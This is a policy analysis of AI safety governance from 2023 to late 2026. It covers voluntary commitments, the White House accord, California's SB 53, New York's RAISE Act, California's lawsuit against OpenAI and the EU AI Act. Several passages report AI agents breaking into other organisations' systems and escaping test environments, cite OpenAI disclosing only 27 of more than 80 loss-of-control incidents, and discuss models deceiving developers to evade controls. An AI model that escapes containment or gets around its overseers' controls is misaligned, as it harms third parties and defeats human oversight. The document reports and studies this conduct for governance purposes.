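Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all sixteen signatories. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the original wording, such as whether the company has a programme to detect insider threats. A company earned a point only if its own public documents showed that it had done what it promised. The researchers ignored leaks and press reports, and stopped collecting evidence on 31 December 2024. Two of them independently scored each company on each indicator and agreed on 76% of the 480 scores. The whole team settled the rest.

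The average score was 53% and no company got full marks.

| Score | Companies |
|---|---|
| 83% | OpenAI |
| 80% | Anthropic |
| 77% | Google |
| 73% | Microsoft |
| 67% | Amazon, Meta |
| 53% | IBM |
| 50% | Adobe, Nvidia, Salesforce |
| 43% | Cohere |
| 37% | Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI |
| 13% | Apple |

The paper lists Adobe's score as 37%, but its averages are only correct if Adobe scored 50%. The six highest-scoring companies were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that publishes advice on carrying out commitments of this kind. They averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other companies. The forum may have helped, but this is weak evidence that it did, because its members include most of the companies that train the largest models. The July 2023 signatories also scored higher than the September group, averaging 69% compared with 45%. Wang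 and colleagues suspect that the commitments were a better fit for the first group's existing practices. If so, some of the highest scores reflect things that the companies would have done without the White House.

Companies scored highest on labelling AI-generated sound and images, averaging 92%. Those without models that generate sound or images got these points automatically, but the eight with such models still averaged 84%. Every company also published its models' capabilities, which helps to sell them.

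The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. Eleven scored zero, and only Anthropic gave evidence of a programme against insider threats. Scores for rewarding people who report flaws were also low, averaging 34%, with eight companies on zero. This is strange, because a company that offers such rewards has good reason to advertise them. All sixteen companies had promised to share information about risks, but only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government.

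A zero in this study doesn't prove that a company broke a commitment. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish evidence, and describing in detail how a company guards its weights could help someone steal them. Apple had only five months between signing and the cut-off date. In other ways the scoring was generous, because the researchers gave credit for small steps even when a company's other conduct worked against the commitment. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children through its work with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child exploitation.

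In an earlier survey, which Wang and colleagues discuss, *MIT Technology Review* asked the first seven signatories directly what they had done, and six answered. The results were similar, with clear progress on red-teaming and labelling and less on sharing information, public reporting and rewards for outsiders. So the weak areas probably don't just reflect what companies choose to put on their websites.

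Neither exercise can show how much the promises changed what companies did, because that requires knowing what each company was doing before it signed. Wang and colleagues recommend that future signatories publish a report after about six months, listing what they did for each commitment and whether they would have done it anyway. They also recommend wording that is precise enough to test and suited to the signatory's business. It makes little sense to ask a company that hardly develops models to make the same promises about model weights as OpenAI.

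### Seoul and the CAISI agreements

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 were narrower and therefore easier to check. Sixteen companies from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and the companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

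METR counted only twelve published frameworks in 2025, so at least four of the sixteen signatories appear to have missed the deadline. One was the Chinese company Zhipu, now called Z.ai. Four of the twelve frameworks gave no conditions for halting development, although the Seoul text called for them. Anyone can check whether a company published a framework on time, but it is much harder to say whether Anthropic's 2026 policy, which makes some delays depend on what rivals do, is consistent with what the company promised in Seoul, and no court or agency has the power to interpret that promise.

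In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed memoranda with the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, that let its staff test their models for risks. These agreements earned the two companies their point for sharing information with the government. In May 2026 the Commerce Department reached similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to therustproof's *The Washington-Silicon Valley Accord* (2026), an anonymous blog post. The post overstates CAISI's power by calling it a "federal gatekeeper", since the agency can't stop a release.

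Such an agreement partly solves the problem faced by the study of the 2023 promises, because the government's own experts can examine the model instead of relying on what companies publish. The public gains less, particularly if CAISI was ordered to stop publishing its findings, as reported.

### The framework under the June 2026 order

On 2 June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to set up early access to models with advanced cyber capabilities. The Federal Register's text of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave them 60 days. The process has several steps:

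1. Officials develop a classified test of cyber capabilities, and the director of the NSA decides how capable a model must be to count as a covered frontier model.
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on passes that threshold.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

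The 30-day period comes before the release to trusted partners, so the public may have to wait longer. The government considered up to 90 days in a May draft, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. Trump ruled out using this part of the order to require a licence or approval for new models.

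The White House announced in early August that the framework was complete but declined to publish it. The framework is not classified, though the tests and the threshold are. "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them," an official said, according to The Next Web. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft.

The publicly known details of the terms come from unnamed sources. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that the framework covers closed models that are state of the art and present a national security risk, but that officials have not clearly defined either condition. Companies should submit a model when it is nearly ready for launch. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment and the company's own employees have limited access to it. The limit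 on employee access could matter a great deal because companies often use new models internally for months before release. Restricting that use would go beyond anything in the order itself.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, appear to fall outside the framework. Their developers would therefore avoid a delay, but some fear that customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved". The exclusion would also apply to the Chinese open-weight models that most worry US officials.

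Critics disagree about whether the framework is too weak or too strong. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants enforceable federal rules, complained that a rulebook for protecting the public doesn't work if only tech companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Both complaints have some merit, because without seeing the text, nobody outside the process can tell whether a company has kept its commitments or whether officials have asked for more than the order allows.

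It's also hard to say how voluntary the framework is. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, a commentary written when the order was still new, Levi, Ridgway and other lawyers at Skadden said that companies that stay out face no penalty but may be at a disadvantage in competing for government contracts, early access to federal cybersecurity resources and selection as trusted partners. The Commerce Department's export order against Anthropic, which preceded wider pre-release access that summer, gave companies another reason to stay on good terms with officials.

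### The White House accord of September 2026

The next commitment seems to have started with a company. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traced the idea to a conversation between Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and the Speaker of the House of Representatives, Mike Johnson, who were sitting together at a state dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in late September. According to *'This is a start'* (Stan, 2026), Zuckerberg then circulated a draft, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, helped to gather support. Administration officials also helped to shape the text before the companies met Trump.

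On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Microsoft and Amazon, which had both made the 2023 promises, attended the meeting but didn't sign. The accord has four layers, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and the company should make sure that its models don't hack into other systems.
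2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The clause on hacking came after Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had reported similar incidents during tests.

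*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves. It also notes that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. The requirement for an outside auditor goes further than the others. Anthropic's annual outside review, for instance, covers only procedure, whereas an auditor under the accord must assess whether the controls work. OpenAI's decision in November to let four outside organisations evaluate its models fits the accord, which may have affected the timing, but the Hugging Face break-in had already given OpenAI a strong reason to do this.

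Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the accord leaves companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, sees the same feature as a promising path to a standard for self-regulation, though he thinks it leaves other questions unanswered. They disagree mainly about whether self-regulation is good enough. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that two of the signatories, Zuckerberg and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, called the accord "a start".

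The accord repeats some of the faults of the 2023 commitments. The companies decide what counts as an adequate control, and Nvidia, which mainly makes chips, accepted the same terms as companies that mainly train models. Each company's auditors report to its board, and none of the reported terms require the company to publish the auditors' findings. But unlike the 2023 commitments, the accord gives named people the job of checking.

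There were no deadlines until 3 December, when the six companies met the administration's AI task force, led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the dates they agreed:

| Step | Due by the end of |
|---|---|
| Staff team in place to watch over the safety of models | December 2026 |
| Outside auditor appointed | December 2026 |
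| Schedule announced for introducing the technical controls | December 2026 |
| Basic company standards in force for the controls | January 2027 |
| Independent directors meet to check whether the company is keeping to the accord (a goal only) | January 2027 |

The dates make some failures easy to see, such as not having an auditor by 31 December. But the audit has no completion deadline. The companies also only "aim" to hold the board meeting, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. A company could meet every deadline with weak controls and an audit that had barely begun.

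### Do promises work when companies fear a law?

A common defence of voluntary commitments is that companies will keep them in order to avoid regulation. The argument needs several premises:

1. Companies expect a law to cost them more than keeping the promise.
2. They believe that lawmakers will probably act if the industry doesn't restrain itself.
3. Lawmakers can tell whether companies are keeping the promise.
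4. The threat lasts for as long as companies are supposed to keep it.

If all four conditions hold, a company has a reason to keep its word. That reason may still be too weak, because a new law would apply to the whole industry. A company that breaks its promise gets all of the savings but bears only part of the cost of the regulation that follows.

The first premise may not always hold. Most companies would presumably rather avoid regulation, but Anthropic and OpenAI both complain that they fall behind when they hold back and their rivals don't. They might prefer a law that also bound their rivals to a voluntary promise, depending on what the law required. If so, the threat of such a law would put little pressure on them.

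The second premise was plausible in 2023, when the companies themselves expected regulations and the Biden administration announced alongside the promises that it would "take decisive action". In September 2026 the evidence was mixed. On the day of the accord, Trump promised not to support calls for "guardrails", and opponents blocked a bill that would have made government access to models compulsory. But the text of the accord leaves open a later move to "codify these steps into laws and regulations", and in a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Companies could reasonably have feared a future Congress more than the current president. In that case the accord may have been partly an attempt to make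 a law less likely. Companies with that motive could still keep the accord, but the motive doesn't guarantee that they will.

The third premise failed in 2023. The White House created no way to monitor the promises, and a team of academics had to make hundreds of judgements to produce even a rough score. Lawmakers could hardly punish companies for breaches that nobody could identify. Breaches of the Seoul commitments were more visible, because a missing document is easy to notice. Several companies still failed to publish one, which suggests that visibility isn't enough if nobody follows up.

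As for the fourth premise, the threat of federal regulation receded when Trump took office in January 2025. If the argument is right, companies should have kept their promises less well after that. But the evidence in the study of the 2023 promises ends three weeks before he took office, and nobody has published a comparable score for the period since. Several leading developers did weaken their pledges to pause, which fits the argument, but competition explains this at least as well.

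The record doesn't refute the argument, but it gives it little support. The average of 53% comes from a period when federal regulation still seemed possible, and it includes things that companies had other reasons to do. The CAISI agreements and the June framework also suggest another explanation for cooperation, which is that companies get something in return. The agreements give them expert testing, and the framework perhaps gives them contracts and a say in who gets early access. The 31 December deadlines will be a weak test of either explanation, because hiring an auditor is cheap. A better test would come if, shortly before a major release, an auditor found that a company's controls did not work.

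## American state laws that hold companies to their own frameworks

The White House accord sets no penalty for a breach, but under an earlier California law, in force since January 2026, a large developer can face a fine for breaking its own published safety framework. No state official approves the framework. New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on safety frameworks and incident reporting. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, compares the three states' laws in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

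### Where enforced self-regulation comes from

The legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite set out the idea of enforced self-regulation in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). Braithwaite had proposed it ten years earlier as a way of controlling corporate crime. Their model has four steps:

1. Each company writes safety rules for its own operations.
2. A regulator approves the rules or sends them back as too weak, and outside groups can comment.
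3. A compliance unit inside the company checks whether managers follow the rules. If managers overrule the unit, it must tell the regulator.
4. The regulator checks the unit's work, and a court can punish the company for breaking the approved rules.

The main argument for holding companies to their own frameworks is that a company knows its own operations better than an official does and can change its rules faster. This argument is fairly strong for frontier AI, where a test can become useless within months.

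Licensing and rules written by a regulator are more familiar than enforced self-regulation, and they leave companies less freedom. Under licensing, OpenAI would have needed an official's approval before releasing Astra. Under a regulator's rule, it could have released Astra without permission, but the model would have had to meet a standard set in advance by an agency, such as how often it must refuse requests for help with cyberattacks. Under enforced self-regulation, OpenAI chooses the standard, but a court can fine it for not following that standard.

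California left out the second step of the model, the regulator's approval. This makes its law much easier to run but also causes the law's main weakness.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

SB 53 succeeded a stricter bill, state senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024. SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety protocol before training, keep the ability to shut the model down and hire an outside auditor every year. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties. A court could therefore have found a release illegal even if the company had followed its own protocol.

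Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models regardless of whether they were used in risky settings, and that smaller models could be just as dangerous. He also convened a group of AI experts, who recommended "trust, but verify". In July 2025 Senator Wiener used their recommendations to expand the previously more modest SB 53 into a disclosure requirement for the largest companies, as his office announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lobbying by the technology industry then weakened the bill. Newsom signed it exactly a year after his veto and, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, called it a blueprint for other states.

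### What SB 53 requires

California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025) applies to anyone who trains, or starts to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Most of its duties and all of its fines apply only to "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue, including affiliates' revenue, in the previous year.

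A large developer must write, publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten matters, including thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors, the security of model weights and the risks of using models internally.

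The company must review the framework every year. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and disclose how far outsiders took part in them. It sends summaries of the risks from internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. It can redact trade secrets and security details from what it publishes.

**Incident reports.** Developers have 15 days to tell the same office about a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours to tell a suitable authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. There are four kinds of incident:

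- someone steals, alters or gains access to model weights without permission, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk actually causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer in order to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so it could at most have been an incident of the last kind. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Politico report that the break-in fell outside the law's disclosure and enforcement rules. OpenAI disclosed it anyway. Wiener calls the gap in the law a mistake, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). SB 1047 might have covered the break-in, because its definition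 of an incident included a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested. But that bill also required a demonstrable increase in the risk of critical harm, and OpenAI could have disputed that there was one.

In August OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation. Developers, including OpenAI's rivals, would have to monitor these models for behavior that could get past a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. Constantin describes OpenAI as the first major AI lab to ask for changes to the law.

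**Whistleblowers.** Under SB 53, a company can't punish a protected employee for reporting a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. A large developer must also let these employees report such concerns anonymously inside the company, but the law protects only staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) attributes the narrow eligibility to late amendments. Suppose an engineer who works on training speed notices that a monitor has been off for weeks. If this breaks a law, the engineer can rely on California's general whistleblower statute. If it is dangerous but legal, SB 53 doesn't protect the engineer.

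Fines under SB 53 depend on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million per violation. Only the state attorney general can sue to collect them, so a competitor or accident victim cannot use the law to collect from the company.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Like SB 1047, that version barred the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it, and the amended act is much closer to SB 53. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

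| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Take reasonable care; don't release a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Publish a framework and follow it | Publish a framework and follow it |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
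| Special whistleblower rules | Yes | Yes | No |

New York also creates an office for frontier AI in its Department of Financial Services, which has experience regulating banks and insurers. A permanent staff could learn to spot a weak framework, whereas California's emergency office mainly receives reports. But New York's office doesn't approve frameworks either, so each company still chooses its own standard.

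### Who holds the five powers under SB 53

| Power | Who holds it | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the rule | The company | It must cover the ten matters |
| Interpreting it | The company day to day, and a court if the attorney general sues | A court works from the company's wording |
| Judging compliance | The company at first, then the attorney general and a court | The state may not know about a breach |
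| Amending it | The company | It must publish a material change, with its reasons, within 30 days |
| Punishing a breach | A court, at the attorney general's request | $1 million per violation |

A company's power to amend its framework is the least restricted. A company that expects to miss a commitment can delete it first, as long as it explains why within a month. The state can't reject the explanation simply because it is poor. How much the other limits matter will depend partly on how the state uses the law. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that how California implements the law will affect AI governance elsewhere in the US and abroad.

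### The reward for writing a vague framework

Under these laws, a company with a specific framework can be fined for conduct that a vaguer framework might permit. For example, one company might promise that outside experts will spend 200 hours trying to break the safeguards before any release, while another with equally capable models promises only "appropriate" outside testing. If a rival announces a launch and both companies release their models after 120 hours of testing, the first has broken its framework and risks a fine of up to $1 million. The second has probably not broken its framework, although it took the same risk with the public.

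A company can lower its expected fines by making its commitments vaguer, without making its model any safer. Suppose a framework contains ten precise commitments and the company has a 5% chance of missing each one in a given year. It should expect half a violation a year, which would cost at most $500,000 if the state caught every breach. If the company rewrites eight of the commitments so that nobody can tell whether it has kept them, the expected cost falls to at most $100,000.

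A saving of $400,000 is trivial for a company with more than $500 million in revenue, so the fine alone probably won't persuade any company to write a vague framework. But such a small fine also won't do much to stop a company from breaking a precise one. Raising the maximum fine would give companies more reason to follow their frameworks, but also more reason to keep them vague. Several responses to this problem each help to some extent.

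Publicity is the simplest source of pressure on companies. SB 53 makes them publish their frameworks, so customers, journalists and researchers can see which ones are evasive. Stelling and colleagues scored companies on their published frameworks, and a company that wants to be known for safety has reason to care about its score. Most companies scored badly, which suggests that many are willing to tolerate a low score, though they may care more now that a framework is a legal document.

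SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about whether a large developer is following its framework. The second company in the example couldn't legally announce that it had done 200 hours of testing. The ban stops a company from writing a weak framework and then advertising a strong one. It does little about a company whose framework and public statements are both vague. The law also excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

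Requiring minimum content goes further towards solving the problem. SB 53 requires a company to describe how it sets thresholds, but the description can satisfy the law without containing a number. The legislature could require measurable thresholds, as the European code of practice does, or a minimum amount of outside testing. Each requirement would shift some of the power to write the rule from the company to the state, which would then have to keep its requirements up to date.

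Ayres and Braithwaite addressed this problem with an approval step, which California left out. With that step, an official could have rejected the word "appropriate" in a company's framework and asked for a number. The official would then need to know whether, say, 200 hours is a lot, and the state would need staff who could win that argument with the company's experts. Companies would also object that an official who can withhold approval for long enough is running a licensing system.

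### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC over the July break-in. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* lists two legal grounds, neither of which is SB 53. The first, the Unfair Competition Law, prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The second, public nuisance, covers interference with rights that a community shares, and California cities and counties have used it against makers of lead paint.

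The state could still use SB 53 in the case, because a breach of another statute can show that a practice was "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law. But Bonta had good reasons to build the case on older laws. They don't require a risk of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, and they let a judge order a company to change its conduct, whereas SB 53 provides only for fines.

Bonta makes three main allegations. He says OpenAI used a flawed environment, without enough monitoring, to test models it knew were dangerous, and missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. He says it misled customers and the public by assuring them that such tests were secure, while failing to follow its own internal policies. And he accuses it of obstructing his investigation by answering subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. According to the complaint,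 as summarised in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

The state wants court orders to end the alleged practices. It also wants the profits OpenAI made from them and a $2,500 penalty from each defendant for every violation. If a court counted one violation per incident, the penalties for 80 incidents and two defendants would total $400,000, less than the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. The total could be far higher, since California courts have sometimes counted a violation for each person a company misled. The court orders probably matter more to OpenAI than the money, because a judge could supervise how it tests its models.

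OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab had identified. He said that OpenAI had responded to the break-in with an "extensive and transparent effort", including technical reports and stronger safeguards, and would keep working with Bonta's office (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

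That answers the nuisance claim better than the deception claim. Anthropic and Meta had reported similar escapes, which may suggest that the escapes were hard to prevent. But whether OpenAI misled anyone depends on what it said and knew. If Bonta wins on this point, companies will have less to gain from keeping their firmest promises out of the framework that SB 53 covers, because a court could still enforce those promises as statements to customers, though companies might also respond by promising less.

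In the same month, four advocacy groups filed a broader case against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). Unlike SB 53, the Unfair Competition Law allows them to sue, but private plaintiffs must first show that they lost money or property, which may be difficult for groups whose main concern is public safety.

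### The contest over preemption

Congress could override all of these state laws with a federal one, which is called preemption. The Trump administration and much of the industry have sought this since 2025. Supporters argue that companies can't sensibly follow fifty different sets of rules for one model, and that national security is a federal matter. Opponents reply that the states acted because Congress didn't, and that removing their laws without an adequate replacement would leave only voluntary commitments. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill.

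President Trump then tried to weaken the state laws without Congress. In a December 2025 executive order, he told the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge them in court and the Commerce Department to list those it considered too burdensome. He also threatened to withhold federal broadband money from some states. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, so SB 53 took effect in January 2026 as planned. Hochul signed the RAISE Act within days of the order, which suggests the threat didn't deter New York.

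The most detailed federal proposal, the draft Great American AI Act, came on 4 June 2026. Its sponsors are Jay Obernolte, a Californian Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The draft would suspend state laws on AI development for three years. In return, frontier developers would face audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The draft would also write existing federal programmes into law (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026).

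The audits would improve on SB 53, which leaves companies to judge their own compliance unless the attorney general steps in. Whether the whole exchange would reduce companies' freedom depends on what the auditors could demand and what happened after a bad audit. Accounts also differ on which state laws would be suspended. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) says the suspension would cover laws related to AI development, which would include SB 53, but Tech Times says it would also freeze consumer protections. Labour unions and consumer advocates opposed the draft, and House Democrats rejected it within hours despite Trahan's support. A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

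Some senators want stronger federal powers. One Senate draft would let the government block a model, but the company could go ahead if officials did nothing. Under a licensing system, it would have to wait for approval. An earlier bill, introduced by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal in September 2025, was closer to licensing. It would have barred developers from releasing an advanced system unless they complied with a federal testing programme, with fines of at least $1 million a day.

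By the following September, members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). The Hugging Face break-in and similar incidents had added to the pressure on Congress to act. *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) found lawmakers more willing to regulate AI development but warned that regulation might take a while. On 29 September, the day of the White House accord, opponents blocked the bill that would have made government access to models mandatory. According to *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (News From The States, 2026), the only AI measure Congress could plausibly have passed before the November elections was a weak one on electricity costs.

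In early December Congress had still not passed a federal safety standard for frontier models or a law preempting state laws. Any bill it doesn't pass by 3 January 2027 will expire, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

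## Rules and oversight in the European Union, Britain and China

Congress has not yet given a federal agency the power to fine a frontier developer for unsafe work, but the European Commission has had that power since 2 August 2026. Britain relies on agreements under which companies let government scientists test their models. China makes companies register public AI services and pass a security assessment before launch. The five powers over a safety rule fall differently in each place:

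| Power | European Union | Britain | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the rule | The company, within duties set by law | The company | The state for public services, the company for most catastrophic risks |
| Interpreting it | The company, then the Commission and the EU courts | The company | Regulators, or the company for its own pledges |
| Judging compliance | The company, then the Commission | The company, with advice from government testers | Regulators, before launch and mostly on content |
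| Amending it | The company for its framework, lawmakers for the duties | The company | The state for its rules, the company for its pledges |
| Punishing a breach | The Commission, by fines | Nobody | Regulators, who can suspend a service |

### The European AI Act and its code of practice

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), usually called the AI Act, puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk". This is a risk that comes from a model's most advanced capabilities and has a significant impact on the EU market, either because the model reaches so many people or because it could harm public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations belongs in this group. That is a tenth of California's threshold, and the Commission can also add smaller models.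 Under *Article 55* of the Act, the company must:

- evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks from the model's development, release or use
- report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against cyberattacks.

The article leaves the details to a code of practice. Independent experts drafted the code with input from companies and other outside groups, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Under its safety chapter, each company writes its own safety framework before putting a model on the market. The framework has to cover four dangers: loss of control; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company must also estimate when its models will pass the highest risk level it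 has defined, and run lighter tests at set points between full evaluations. It has two days to report an incident that seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, compared with the 15 days California usually allows.

Under the code, companies should also go ahead with a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable. As in California, the company decides what "acceptable" means, but the Commission, unlike California's attorney general, can tell the company that its definition is inadequate. This brings the European system closer to Ayres and Braithwaite's model of enforced self-regulation, though a company still doesn't need approval of its framework before releasing a model. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the European rules cover more models, more risks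 and more kinds of harm than any current US state law.

### Signing, refusing and signing in part

A company signs the code when a senior executive sends the European Commission a form. There is no deadline for signing, and a company can withdraw at any time. The Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot are not on the list.

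xAI signed only the safety chapter. It said that other parts of the code would harm innovation and that the copyright rules went too far. Meta refused to sign at all. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and contained measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", as Kroet (2025) reported.

Meta still has to obey the Act. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that a company outside the code must show by other means that it complies, for instance with a "gap analysis" that compares its measures with those in the code. It may also face more requests for information and for access to its models. When a company signs, the Commission mainly checks whether it follows the code. Signatories could also expect smaller fines, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Meta refused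 to sign and kept its European business, so the US government exaggerated when it accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. But a company that refuses may well end up measuring itself against the code anyway.

The companies also have some control over amendments. The AI Office will review the code at least every two years, but an update binds only the signatories that sign the new text. A company can decline a stricter version and prove compliance in another way.

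### What the Commission can do since August 2026

The European Commission can now demand documents and evaluate models. It can do so even before a model's release, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Under Article 93 of the AI Act (European Commission, *Article 93*), it can then request that a company take steps to comply with the law, add safeguards against a risk that an evaluation has shown to be serious, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Before making a request, the AI Office can open a "structured dialogue" with the company. If the company offers commitments during these talks, the Commission can make them legally binding, which the White House accord cannot do.

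Lawyers disagree about how strong these powers are. Barry Scannell of the Irish law firm William Fry told the regulatory news service MLex (2026) that the AI Office cannot keep a model off the European market and can impose nothing stronger than fines. The apparent conflict with Article 93 is small in practice, because the article lets the Commission "request" a withdrawal rather than carry one out, and a company that refuses risks a fine. Scannell also said that a restriction might achieve little if people can still find the model online.

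A company with a worldwide turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion under the EU's AI Act, more than a thousand times the maximum for a single violation of California's SB 53. The AI Office also has more ways than California to learn about a breach. Anyone working with a model's developer can report to the office through a confidential whistleblower channel, and a panel of 60 independent experts supports the office's work, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

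### The investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission began by sending questions to more than 30 AI companies around the world. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said the questions covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring how people use the models. The AI Office also wanted to know whether companies run models in environments that the models cannot break out of.

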